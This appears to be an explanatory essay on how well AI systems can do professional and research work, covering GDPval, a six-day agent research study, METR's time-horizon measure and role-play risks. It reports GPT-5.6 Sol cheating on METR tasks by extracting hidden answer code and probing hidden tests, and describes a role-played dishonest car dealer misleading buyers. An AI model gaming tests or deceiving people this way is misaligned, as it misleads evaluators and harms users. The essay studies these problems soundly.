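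Both tests leave out parts of the job, so even a perfect score on either wouldn't show that a system could hold the job. GDPval gives the model all the background in one prompt, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the prompts and left it to work out where to find data or how to approach the problem. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking with the client or working in a team.

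The GDPval study also estimates how much time a model would save if an expert checked its work and redid anything that wasn't good enough:

time with the model = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × expert's own time

An expert needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to check the model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent. If the expert checks every version and redoes the 61 percent that don't win, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone, compared with 90 times as fast if nobody checks or redoes the model's work. With a win rate below about 28 percent, using the model would take longer than having the expert do the task alone.

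The formula is pessimistic in one way, because an expert can often fix a weak draft instead of starting again. When GPT-5 lost a comparison, graders most often described its work as acceptable but worse than the professional's. However, the formula leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that the expert misses. The graders rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. That is nearly 2 in every 100 tasks. In many professional jobs, a person who made such mistakes that often would soon be dismissed.

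These scores are a year old, and newer systems probably do better on both tests. OpenAI's models had already been improving steadily on GDPval.

### Six days on an unanswered research question

The work in those two tests came with a description of what to deliver. Research often doesn't, because nobody knows in advance what the answer will look like. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the structure and control of personas in language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle.

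Each question went to an agent, a program that let Claude Opus 4.8 run code, search the web and rent processors. The agents had six days and a $3,000 budget for using the model. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

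The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' own. The agents mainly struggled to judge what their results meant. The persona agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. The other agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

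Other AI tools reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when rethinking the experiments would have been better. They stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

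The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same problems.

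The comparison with people is less fair. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and nobody gave human researchers the same question and six days to answer it. Many would probably have failed too, although a good researcher might have kept exploring longer or admitted the question was still open. Two papers is also a very small sample. The study is therefore better evidence of how the agents failed than of how far they are from human researchers.

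Still, the agents did more than imitate research. The researchers found no significant sign that the agents had faked or hidden results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The reviewer was also interested in the persona agent's finding that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make it broadly misaligned.

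### Passing the test without doing the task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the 50 percent time horizon to summarise how long a task a model can handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the method. The model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, and METR estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

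Suppose a model succeeds at 90 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of ten-hour tasks and 10 percent of hundred-hour tasks. Its 50 percent time horizon is 10 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the hours measure how long a person would need. The model might finish in a few minutes. A 10-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for a working day, since it would fail half of the ten-hour tasks.

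In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested on the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it included code designed to reveal the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions.

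| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

A small example shows how the same attempts can give such different results. Suppose a model tries 10 long tasks, solves 3 properly, cheats on 5 and fails 2. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 80 percent if it counts as success. If the tester excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent, but only half of the tasks remain. When METR excluded such attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. METR's highest estimate is far longer than any of the tasks, so it depends on extending the trend well beyond the data. METR considers none of its three estimates a robust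 measurement.

Counting cheating as success measures only how often the model satisfied the scorer. A customer who orders a program needs it to work on inputs that the tests don't cover, so a program that just returns the expected answers is useless to them. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, comes closer to measuring the work done. But it can underestimate competence, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might change the score without any change in the model's ability.

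Cheating makes a system less suited to a role even when it is able to do the work. An employer who can't rely on a worker to do the task as agreed has to check everything, and the GDPval figures show how much of the time saved can go into checking.

### When a played role has real effects

A model can play a bank robber in a story without taking any money, but if it has access to a real account, it can move real money whatever character it is playing.

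*Role-Play with Large Language Models* argues that a chatbot that can send email, post on social media or use a bank account can do real harm even if it is only playing a role. For a person who has lost money by sending it to a real account because of a chatbot's lie, the role-play is little consolation. The paper adds that a chatbot merely acting out an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a person under serious threat.

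One of their examples is a model that plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat both, the model has to mislead the first about the age and the second about the mileage. It has to keep track of what each buyer knows, which takes more than sounding like a dishonest dealer. A buyer who pays too much loses real money, even though the model is playing a role.

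Role play may explain why a model did something, but the behaviour can still do harm. A developer who gives a model access to email or money has to consider what every character the model might play could do with them.

A model can therefore have a professional's effect on people without having the professional's duties. A patient who stays at home during an emergency on a chatbot's advice is in as much danger as one who does so on a doctor's, but only the doctor can lose a licence for giving it.
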